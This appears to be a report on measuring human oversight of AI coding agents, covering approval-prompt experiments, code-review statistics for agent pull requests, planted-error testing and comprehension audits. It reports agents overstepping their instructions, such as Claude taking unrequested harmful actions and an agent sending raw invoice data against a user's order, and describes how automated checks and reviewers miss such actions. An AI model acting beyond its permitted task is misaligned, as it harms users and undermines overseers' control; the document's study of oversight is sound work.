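The testers had no stake in the code, so they lost nothing by approving the deletion of a stranger's test files, and they may well have assumed that the researchers had taken precautions. Some may have read and understood the command and approved it anyway. The experiment would count them as failures, although they might have refused if the files had been their own. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating their work, which would tend to make them more careful, and the danger was meant to be obvious. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

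Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team customers. The counts are simple and the vendor recorded the approvals, so any bias is more likely to have come from the design, such as the choice of commands. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe prompts. Without that number, readers cannot tell from the catch rate whether testers recognised danger or occasionally refused prompts at random.

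Clearly dangerous commands are also relatively easy for an automated check to catch. An earlier version did less well on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The average of 13.6% does not describe someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and the company conceded that for such a person the switch to auto mode is "arguably a regression".

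Data from real projects are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were working on their own code, so the lack of a stake cannot explain the difference. However, a model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval might have been doing riskier work.

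Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that the automated check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The experiment leaves little doubt that a catch rate can be very low while approvals continue as usual, but 13.6% is a much less reliable estimate of how any particular team would do.

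### Experiments in which people caught more

People have done far better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran a preregistered study of 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and approved 94% of the actions the task required.

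The miss rate depends heavily on which approvals count as misses. Among those 34 people, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some of the approvals that Yan scored as failures were probably deliberate, because the call seemed helpful.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, refused 45% of the unsafe requests. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so even someone who reads the prompt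 carefully cannot see the problem.

Volunteers refused considerably more unsafe requests when they had better information. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps refused 67.5% of unsafe requests. Others saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the action and refused 76%, although that further gain could be due to chance. This second group took a median of 33 seconds per decision, twice as long as people with the conventional prompt, and refused a few more of the safe requests. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

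The largest of these tests was an online game about approving an agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players missed one in three threats across 40,000 plays. Its author admits that several commands were ambiguous because their danger depended on details the player could not see.

In all three studies, participants only had to judge requests. Unsafe requests were also common, at 39% in Yan's study and half in Hossain and colleagues' study. The paid testers, by contrast, had coding to do and met one planted danger in a session that could run past 50 prompts, which is much closer to a developer's working day. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much of the gap comes from the rarity of danger and how much from the competing work.

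Together they allow a rough estimate of *q*. The testers' 13.6% is a catch rate, so it equals *q* × *d*, where *d* is the chance that inspection finds the fault. If everyone who read the dangerous command refused it, *d* was 1 and about 14% of the testers read it. If readers recognised danger only as often as the volunteers with a conventional prompt, *d* was 0.45 and about 30% read it. After 50 prompts, the same calculation gives 5% to 11%. These estimates would be higher if some testers understood the command and approved it anyway. They are a more defensible starting point than the 97% approval rate for a team auditing approval prompts without its own measurements.

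## Measuring whether AI-written code is reviewed

Pull requests on public projects leave a lasting record of who reviewed them, when, and with what comments, so researchers can study code review on a much larger scale than they can study approval prompts. But none of the studies in this section planted faults in the code, so none measures how often reviewers catch them. The studies count traces of review, and it is hard to tell from those traces how much inspection took place.

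### Review before coding agents

Much review of human-written code was already light. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had reviews without a single comment. An LGTM ("looks good to me") smell is a sign that a review was superficial. Checking reviews by hand, the researchers found this smell 3.5 times as often in reviews without comments as in reviews with them. Developers were also more likely to make further changes after an approval without comments, and when they did, the version the reviewer had approved was not the final one.

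A reviewer who leaves no comments may still have read the change carefully, since a correct three-line change may not need any. Gön and colleagues found no significant difference in how often projects reopened the associated issues (the bug reports or tasks that a change was meant to resolve). This is only mildly reassuring, because people don't reopen an issue unless they notice that something is still wrong.

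Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* reports a similar pattern in pull requests merged from January 2023 onwards. Reviewers approved 46% without comment, and for another 19% all the reviews together contained fewer than three words, most often some version of "LGTM", a thumbs-up or a thank-you. Graphite sells code review tools, so it has an interest in showing that review needs improving. Some approvals may not involve a person. Voss notes in *The Merge Is the Signature* that many projects let a rule merge routine updates, which leaves the same record as a person's approval.

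If a team finds 65% silent approvals today, that does not necessarily mean, therefore, that its code review has declined. To find out, the team needs to compare that figure with its own from before it used agents, or with the figure for human-written code in the same projects.

### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed the same reviewers over time. From AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted on GitHub in 2025, they selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. Together, these people submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

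| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose gradually, from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in the second half, and 28% approved less often.

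A pull request on GitHub can collect several reviews, and each can approve, request changes or simply comment, so an approval rate of 28% does not mean that reviewers turned down the rest. About 61% of the earliest reviews and 52% of the latest were comments without a verdict. If a reviewer who used to comment twice before approving now comments once, their approval rate rises from a third to a half, even though they approved every pull request in both periods.

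Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, 37.8% of these reviews were approvals, compared with 30.7% for agents' pull requests. By June, the approval rate for human-written pull requests had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents. So reviewers were not becoming more lenient towards everyone. However, this compares groups of reviews month by month, because too few people had reviewed enough in both periods for the researchers to follow them individually.

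### Testing the three explanations

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely because nothing had gone wrong. The researchers favour the last explanation, that reviewers became habituated, and think this happened under a growing workload. Their main evidence is that comments fell as approvals rose, and that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the code would approve more often but inspect it just as closely.

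That argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but the number of comments also depends on how much reviewers find wrong. If the code improved, equally careful reviewers would write fewer comments and approve more. The shift towards approvals could account for most of the fall in comments. If approvals never came with comments on specific lines and all other reviews averaged 1.4, the shift alone would lower the average from 1.01 to 0.81, close to the 0.79 that the study found. Some approvals come with comments, so this exaggerates the effect, but the rise in approvals and the fall in comments may still be largely the same trend.

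Most importantly, the study has no measure of whether the code improved, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. All four of the main agents received updates during 2025. The researchers tried to rule out improvement indirectly:

- Approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the date. But for any one reviewer the two rise together, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating them.
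- People who reviewed several agents became more lenient towards Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts. This makes it unlikely that a single agent's improvement explains the trend, but all three may have improved.
- The typical pull request did not get smaller. It could still have become better.

Reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent does well and stopped giving it other tasks. The code they saw would then get better as they gained experience, even if the agent never changed.

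*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones in popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. This gives reviewers some reason to treat an agent's work like a colleague's, but it does not show that agents improved over the months in which approvals rose. The chance of a project merging an agent's pull request also stayed fairly stable over time. It would probably have risen if reviewers had increasingly accepted work they would once have refused, though the study that found rising approvals covered a different set of projects.

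The evidence on workload is also mixed. The median wait between a pull request opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones, which fits a growing backlog. But longer waits were not clearly associated with more approvals (the correlation was 0.08, which could easily be chance). The wait also includes nights, meetings and anything else the reviewer was doing, so it is a very poor measure of how long anyone spent reading.

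*Habituation at the Gate* is therefore good evidence that people changed how they reviewed agents' code, but only weak evidence of why. The results are consistent with reviewers disengaging, but careful reviewers could also have produced them if the code was improving.

### Pull requests with no recorded review

Many agent pull requests have no visible review at all. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them, also from AIDev, and found no recorded review for 20,621, or 61%. AI systems alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both took part in reviewing 4,034. People therefore left a visible trace on 5,350 pull requests, or 16%. (The paper's text says that 40% of the reviewed pull requests had both kinds of reviewer, but its own counts make it 31%.)

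Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed because they could not tell a silent approval from no review, so their 61% may include agents' work that people did review. By the same standard, many of the pre-agent pull requests that Gön and colleagues studied would also count as unreviewed.

The comparison with human authors is more informative. In projects where the researchers had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. In these projects, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 74% in the remaining projects. The headline figure therefore comes mostly from projects where the researchers had no human pull requests to compare.

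About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. Someone giving such an order may have read the code closely or may only have seen a red warning. A dashboard that counts every human comment as review would treat both cases as oversight.

A lack of review comments is more worrying when the code has problems a reviewer could have raised. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI-written pull requests in popular Python projects that had no comments or discussion. Many made the code substantially more complex and introduced problems that automated quality tools could detect, but the projects merged them anyway. These tools mostly flag style and structure, so the finding does not show that the merged code was faulty, but it suggests that the lack of comments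 was not always because the code was flawless.

Findings from public projects may not hold for companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company through a "2x mandate", a push for higher output. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Some of the decline was deliberate policy, because the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. Human review declined for the company's code in general, and AI-written pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments.

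### The same number of reviews and many more lines

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. They compared pull requests merged by 224 organisations in early 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with those from October 2025 to June 2026. The share of ordinary contributors' pull requests that another person had formally reviewed barely changed. It was about 78% in early 2024, and in June 2026 it was 79% for pull requests without detectable AI use and 71% for those with it. That gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors, which suggests that a few busy projects cause most of it.

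Review comments fell much further. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 1.8 for pull requests without detectable AI use and 1.4 for those with it, or 46% and 36% of the earlier rate. Bodkin and colleagues call this "suggestive of reduced attention".

Part of the fall in comments per line is due to the growth in the number of lines. Among regular contributors, the median increase in submitted code was 183%. Based on the monthly counts, the average reviewed pull request without detectable AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell from about 1.45 to 1.10, a drop of 24% per pull request compared with 54% per line. AI-assisted pull requests also received about 1.1 comments each in June 2026, and their rate per line was lower only because they were longer, at about 770 lines.

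If the extra lines are ordinary code that needs reading, the larger fall is the better guide, because each line gets less scrutiny. But the count includes generated files and copies of other projects' code, which reviewers sensibly skip. AI reviewers may also have pointed out simple mistakes before a person got to them, and the study does not count their comments. Its methods detect only some AI use, so the group "without detectable AI use" probably contains a good deal of AI-written code.

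Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 "fleet" accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, but did not check whether AI wrote the code. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so much of the decline comes from other, often newer, projects. Fleet accounts also grew from about 5% to 15% of merged pull requests, which helped lower the share of all pull requests with a human review from 76% to 68%. Data on ordinary contributors alone would not show this decline.

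### Projects that began reviewing more

One large study found, by contrast, that human review of agent code became more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers the full histories of 2,860 GitHub projects that had used both agents and human authors. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the share for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14%. The share of projects that merged every agent pull request without review also fell, from 34% to 13%.

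Agent pull requests also took longer to merge. The median time from opening to merging was about 20 minutes in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026, still well below the eight hours for human-written ones.

The projects that skipped reviews merged 69% of agents' changes to tests without review, 41% of their refactorings (changes that reorganise code without altering what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes ranged only from 8% to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects decide what to review by how risky it seems.

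It may be sensible for reviewers with limited attention to inspect some code less closely, but tests are a questionable choice for this. A bad test does not immediately harm a product's users, but it can let later faults through, especially where reviewers rely on passing tests.

Whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than humans' depends on who counts as the author. The developer who started the agent was the only person involved in 40.1% of agent pull requests, while the author was the only person involved in 21.5% of human-written ones. These figures give every project equal weight and cover the whole period. If the developer counts as the author, an independent person looked at about 25% of the agents' pull requests and 48% of the humans'. If the agent counts as the author, the developer becomes an independent reviewer, and the figure for agents rises to about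 66%.

There is a case both for and against counting a developer's check of code they asked an agent to write as an independent review. The developer did not write the code and can look at it with fresh eyes, but they also chose the task, want it finished and may share the agent's misunderstanding of it. An organisation that requires two people to approve sensitive changes should not count this developer as the second approver.

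### How the findings can all be true

Agarwal and colleagues say their trend runs opposite to the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured different things, mostly over different periods. Yu and colleagues studied how individual reviewers changed, using data from January to July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues studied whether anyone reviewed a pull request at all, mainly from May 2025 to February 2026. The 61% that Duma and colleagues found in data from 2025 is close to the share of unreviewed merges that Agarwal and colleagues found for the middle of that year.

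People can easily review more pull requests while inspecting less in each review. Suppose that in mid-2025 people reviewed half of an agent's pull requests and inspected the code in 80% of those reviews, so they inspected 40% of its work. If early in 2026 they reviewed 88% but inspected the code in only 45% of those reviews, they would still have inspected about 40%. Coverage would have improved a lot and the average review would have become much worse, but *q*, the chance that a person inspects an item, would have stayed about the same. The 80% and 45% figures are invented because no study of pull requests has measured how often reviewers inspect the code.

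If careful newcomers keep joining a project, its average may also stay the same even as each reviewer pays less attention every month.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how the studies define review. For February 2026, Bodkin and colleagues found no human review for 38% of ordinary contributors' AI-assisted pull requests, while Agarwal and colleagues found none for about 12% of agents' pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues required a formal review by someone other than the author, whereas Agarwal and colleagues also counted a pull request as reviewed if only the developer had been active on it. The two studies also sampled different projects, so the definitions may not account for the whole gap.

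Review also varies between pull requests in ways that averages don't show, and some AI-written code evidently gets a thorough examination while some gets none. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said that their effort depends on whether an AI-written pull request has a clear scope, an explanation, evidence beyond passing tests and a person who will take responsibility for it. It also cites Zhong and colleagues' analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code.

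The studies suggest that people still review most pull requests from ordinary contributors, but they write fewer comments on larger changes, and some accounts and kinds of change get little visible review. It is not known whether reviewers catch fewer faults. If the changes they skip are the safe ones, they may inspect a larger share of the faulty code than of the code overall.

### What a team can learn from its own logs

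A team can get closer to an answer by linking its review records to what happened after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), for example, tracks how often merged agent pull requests need a follow-up fix and uses human-written ones as a baseline. If changes approved without comment need more fixes than similar changes that people discussed, the lack of discussion is probably letting faults through. The method misses faults that nobody has found yet, which is a serious gap if nobody is reading the code.

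Review logs are most useful when the team separates agents' work from human work, splits both by type of change, and removes approvals and comments made by software. The team should also follow the same reviewers over time, since a change in who reviews can look like a change in how people review. A worrying trend is a reason to investigate. Bodkin and colleagues, for instance, would use such measures only to help choose which work to examine in a comprehension audit.

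| Measure | What it can show | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Whether the same reviewers have started to treat agents' work differently | It rises when code improves or needs fewer rounds of review, as well as when people stop reading |
| Comments, per review or per thousand lines | That someone engaged with particular lines, and where such engagement is becoming rare | Good code attracts few comments, generated files inflate the line count, and "LGTM" or an order to an agent may count as a comment |
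| Time from opening to review | The most time a reviewer could have spent after the pull request opened; 30 seconds is too short to read 600 lines | Long intervals are mostly waiting, and a developer who started the agent may have read the code beforehand |
| Coverage, the share with a recorded human review | Which accounts and types of change get no visible human review | It counts a click as a review, can miss people who read without commenting, and depends on who counts as the author |

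## Testing reviewers with planted errors and comprehension audits

Reviewers may approve work quickly because they have good reason to trust it or because they are not paying attention, and logs alone are not enough to tell which. A more direct test is to plant known errors in the work. Approving a planted error is always a mistake, so the share that reviewers stop measures their catch rate.

The test measures how much protection reviewers provide, not whether they are behaving sensibly. If an agent's code is nearly always right, a busy reviewer may reasonably decide to skim it, and will then miss planted errors. Whether skimming is acceptable depends on how often real faults occur and how much harm they do.

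### Checking without finding the fault

An experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026) showed that people can do a lot of checking and still miss a fault. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks and visibly failed the automated checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, a fault that the checks missed. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

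In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 silent-defect tasks and traced how far the participant got in each.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
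|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Corrected the fault | 28, including 2 by other routes |

An activity log would have recorded extra checking in 92% of these tasks, but participants corrected the fault in only 39%. The biggest drop was between doing any check and doing a relevant one. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In five others, they produced output that exposed the fault but didn't realise it.

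Most of these participants inspected the work (high *q*), but their inspections often failed (low *d*), so a missed planted error doesn't prove that nobody inspected the work.

Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed or failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they did not. They also spent longer on the tasks they got right (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though part of the difference is the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it.

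The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The overall rate rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first-round results. They were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and so may suspicion, since one participant concluded from the results that there might be "a trap in the questions".

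Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how participants handled silent defects after a visible failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects (50%) when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful but that a single success is enough to undo the effect. They call the evidence suggestive because the 11 tasks came from only six people.

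The 9% rate is another reason for caution. If the extra care had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, the share of silent defects that participants resolved when the defect came before the visible failure in a round. The difference between the two groups remained after adjusting for task difficulty, so the six people may have been weaker programmers or unlucky.

### Projected threats at airports

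Airports have long used planted errors to test security screeners. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in passengers' bags, so a screener's ordinary work shows little about how well they would detect one. *Threat image projection* software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag again with the projection removed.

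Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with better projection scores also did better in the covert tests, where a score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of finding the real item by nearly half. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected ones. The scores were useful for comparing screeners and following changes over time, but overstated how many real threats they would catch.

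Some projected threats are too easy to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images, and the screeners considered about a third unrealistic. Sometimes the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay where no attacker would leave it, such as on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected into bags, where there was something to hide them.

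Planting errors may also change how people work. In a laboratory experiment for Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), 71 professional screeners examined one set of images in which one in eight contained a threat and another in which half did. When threats were more common, screeners caught a larger share of them but also raised more false alarms. Buser concluded that they had become more willing to flag a bag, but no better at recognising threats. The screeners knew in advance how common threats would be, but the effect on false alarms grew during the first part of the session, as they encountered threats. Telling reviewers that errors exist may therefore change their behaviour less than letting them encounter the errors.

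Both of these rates are far above the 1% to 4% that airports use, so the experiment does not show how much projection improves detection at a real checkpoint. The airport records don't show this either. They contain no usable figures for false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as an oversized bottle. In code review, planted errors will probably make reviewers quicker to reject work, including sound work. A team that records only the errors caught could mistake this for better inspection.

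### How to plant errors in AI work

No study has tested a complete programme of planted errors in the everyday review of AI work. The following procedure combines experience from airports with findings from the coding experiments.

1. *Choose realistic faults.* Bugs that the team discovered after merging are a good source, because they have already got past its checks. Run the automated tests on each one and keep those that pass, since these are the faults for which the team depends on a person. Ask engineers who will not take the test whether each fault looks like something the agent would produce. Include a few that anyone who read the change would notice. If reviewers miss those, they are probably not reading. If they miss only the subtle ones, they may be reading without success.

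2. *Keep the faults out of production.* For an approval prompt, change only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers, so that approval cannot run the dangerous command. For a pull request, plant the fault in a copy that the software will refuse to merge whatever the reviewer decides. Someone other than the reviewers should keep a list of the faults and reveal each one straight after the decision. The reviewer then examines the real change.

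3. *Set the rate.* A team that reviews 1,000 pull requests a quarter would plant 20 errors at a rate of 2% and 100 at a rate of 10%. A higher rate produces results sooner, but it takes up more of the reviewers' time and is more likely to change how they behave. Choose the items at random and include some late in long sessions. Reviewers should know that the programme exists but not which items are part of it.

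4. *Score the results.* Count an error as caught only if the reviewer identifies it. Someone who rejects the change because of a badly named variable has not caught the missing refund. Keep a record of how often reviewers refuse unaltered work too, and report the results separately for each kind of fault.

5. *Act on them.* Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a miss could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. In the European Union, airport screeners whose scores fall below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

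The second step can have a side effect. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projection. Reviewers who raise a concern could make the same mistake when they learn that nobody planted a fault. Learning this should make the concern more urgent, because any fault in the work would be real.

Mitchell and colleagues also point out that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to rate performance. A measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to improve their score. Reviewers who fear a bad rating might learn to recognise the planted errors without checking the rest of the work any more carefully. Regularly replacing the planted errors helps. The European airport replaced at least 10% of its projected images each year, and scores still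 rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images.

A testing programme can run for years without its results being of much use, as happened in US airport security. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some airports had not sent their projection results to the national database as required. GAO said this limited what the agency in charge of airport security could learn about training its staff. Inspectors also submitted nine security weaknesses from covert tests to a process set up in 2015 to fix them, but none had been formally resolved by September 2018, Defense Daily reported from a later GAO review.

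### What 20 or 100 planted errors can show

A catch rate from a small test is only an estimate. If reviewers catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the true rate will usually lie within about

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This is the 95% confidence interval, the range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of such tests. If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors, the margin is about 21 percentage points with 20 errors and 10 points with 100. The formula is inaccurate for small tests and for catch rates near 0% or 100%, so the table uses the Wilson interval, a better approximation.

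| Share of planted errors caught | Likely range with 20 errors | Likely range with 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% to 30% | 6% to 17% |
| 60% | 39% to 78% | 50% to 69% |
| 90% | 70% to 97% | 83% to 94% |

Twenty planted errors are enough to distinguish a team that catches nearly everything from one that catches almost nothing, but too few to track a gradual decline. If the catch rate fell from 60% in one quarter to 40% in the next, with 20 errors in each, the difference could easily be due to chance. With 100 errors in each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

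These ranges cover only chance variation, and the choice of faults can matter more. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another, where the agent's code merged classes that ran back to back in the same room. A team that planted only one of these faults could repeat the test many times and still not learn how well its reviewers catch other faults. It should use many different faults and keep the mix similar from one quarter to the next.

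Judging individual reviewers takes far more data. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups or getting a first indication about a person, took roughly 100 projections per screener, as long as the images were difficult enough. For decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average. As scores rose towards the maximum, screeners differed less, so more projections were needed for the same reliability. In the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 projections per person, more than any screener saw.

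Buser and colleagues found that a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, described well how reliability grew with the number of projections. If 100 projections give a reliability of 0.7, the formula predicts about 0.32 for 20, so about two-thirds of the variation in people's scores would be due to chance. Code reviewers may differ from each other more or less than screeners do, which would change these figures. But a team that plants 20 errors a quarter among eight reviewers gives each of them only two or three. That is too few to judge individual reviewers, so the team should use the results to judge its review process.

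### Asking people to explain their work

Planted errors suit work that arrives in many small pieces. They are harder to use on a large research project, where a fault in the wrong place could waste an expensive experiment, and where people may approve every piece without anyone understanding the whole. Bodkin and colleagues could not tell from review data from 224 organisations whether anyone had understood the code. They propose testing this directly with *comprehension audits*, in which the people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent experts without help from AI.

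The auditors choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. The auditors study the code, results and history before they tell the team, then call a meeting at short notice. The meeting resembles the oral examination of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or compose answers, and they must say if they learned something only after making the contribution.

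For each important part of the work, at least one person must be able to answer the auditors' questions. The team must thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and the process that led to it, and must know the results well. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior more fully than the field as a whole can.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release, and the company can be forced to withdraw earlier releases. If a team doesn't hold the meeting in time, it faces the same restrictions as after a failure until it does. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

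Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with a fictional team whose software tries out many training set-ups and automatically promotes the best result. Its tests pass, and someone has reviewed every pull request. The team lead explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes runs that stop early. When the auditor asks to see where this happens, a colleague finds that the code gives those runs the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody in the room knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

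In a second invented case, an engineer leaves an odd test result out of a report and cannot justify doing so. But the engineer knows the cause is unresolved, can list the likely explanations and understands the problem when the auditor raises it. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether they make good decisions about it.

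### How many audits are enough

Suppose that a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, and that auditors pick *n* of them at random. Each audit has a chance of 1 − *f* of ending in a pass. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that 17 audits all end in a pass is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%, so the auditors would have just over a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching 99% takes 44 audits if one contribution in ten would fail, and 90 if one in twenty would.

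The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the 17 audits would have a 90% chance of finding one, and reaching 99% would take 35 audits. The assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful, because a team that has lost track of one project has probably lost track of others. The company therefore learns less from 17 audits spread over four teams than from 17 spread over 17 teams. Even 17 passes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16%.

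### Objections to comprehension audits

An obvious way to beat an audit is to cram for it. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unpredictable follow-up questions and documents from the time of the original work to prevent this. These measures make cramming harder, but a capable engineer with an AI tutor can learn a lot in a few days. The company would at least end up with someone who understands the work, although too late to inform the approval.

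The auditors may also be too lenient, especially if the company pays them or can withdraw their access. Bodkin and colleagues want a separate board to oversee the auditors, and would prefer that the law require audits and not let companies choose their own auditors. They concede that few organisations can do this work and that most of those depend on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

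Engineers may also be blamed for systems that their managers pushed them to build faster than anyone could understand. The proposal makes understanding a collective duty, places the consequences on the organisation and rules out disciplinary action. That is the right design, but it works only if staff believe they won't be punished, and they might doubt this because a manager could still hold a failed audit against them if it delayed a major release.

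Competition gives companies a reason to weaken the audits over time, because a company that pauses may fall behind one that does not. Bodkin and colleagues answer that companies also have an interest in understanding their own systems, and that published results would make backsliding easier to see. They accept that the strongest protection would be an outside rule binding all competitors. They also respond to people who would let AI systems review each other's research with no human understanding, saying that nobody has yet shown such review to be adequate.

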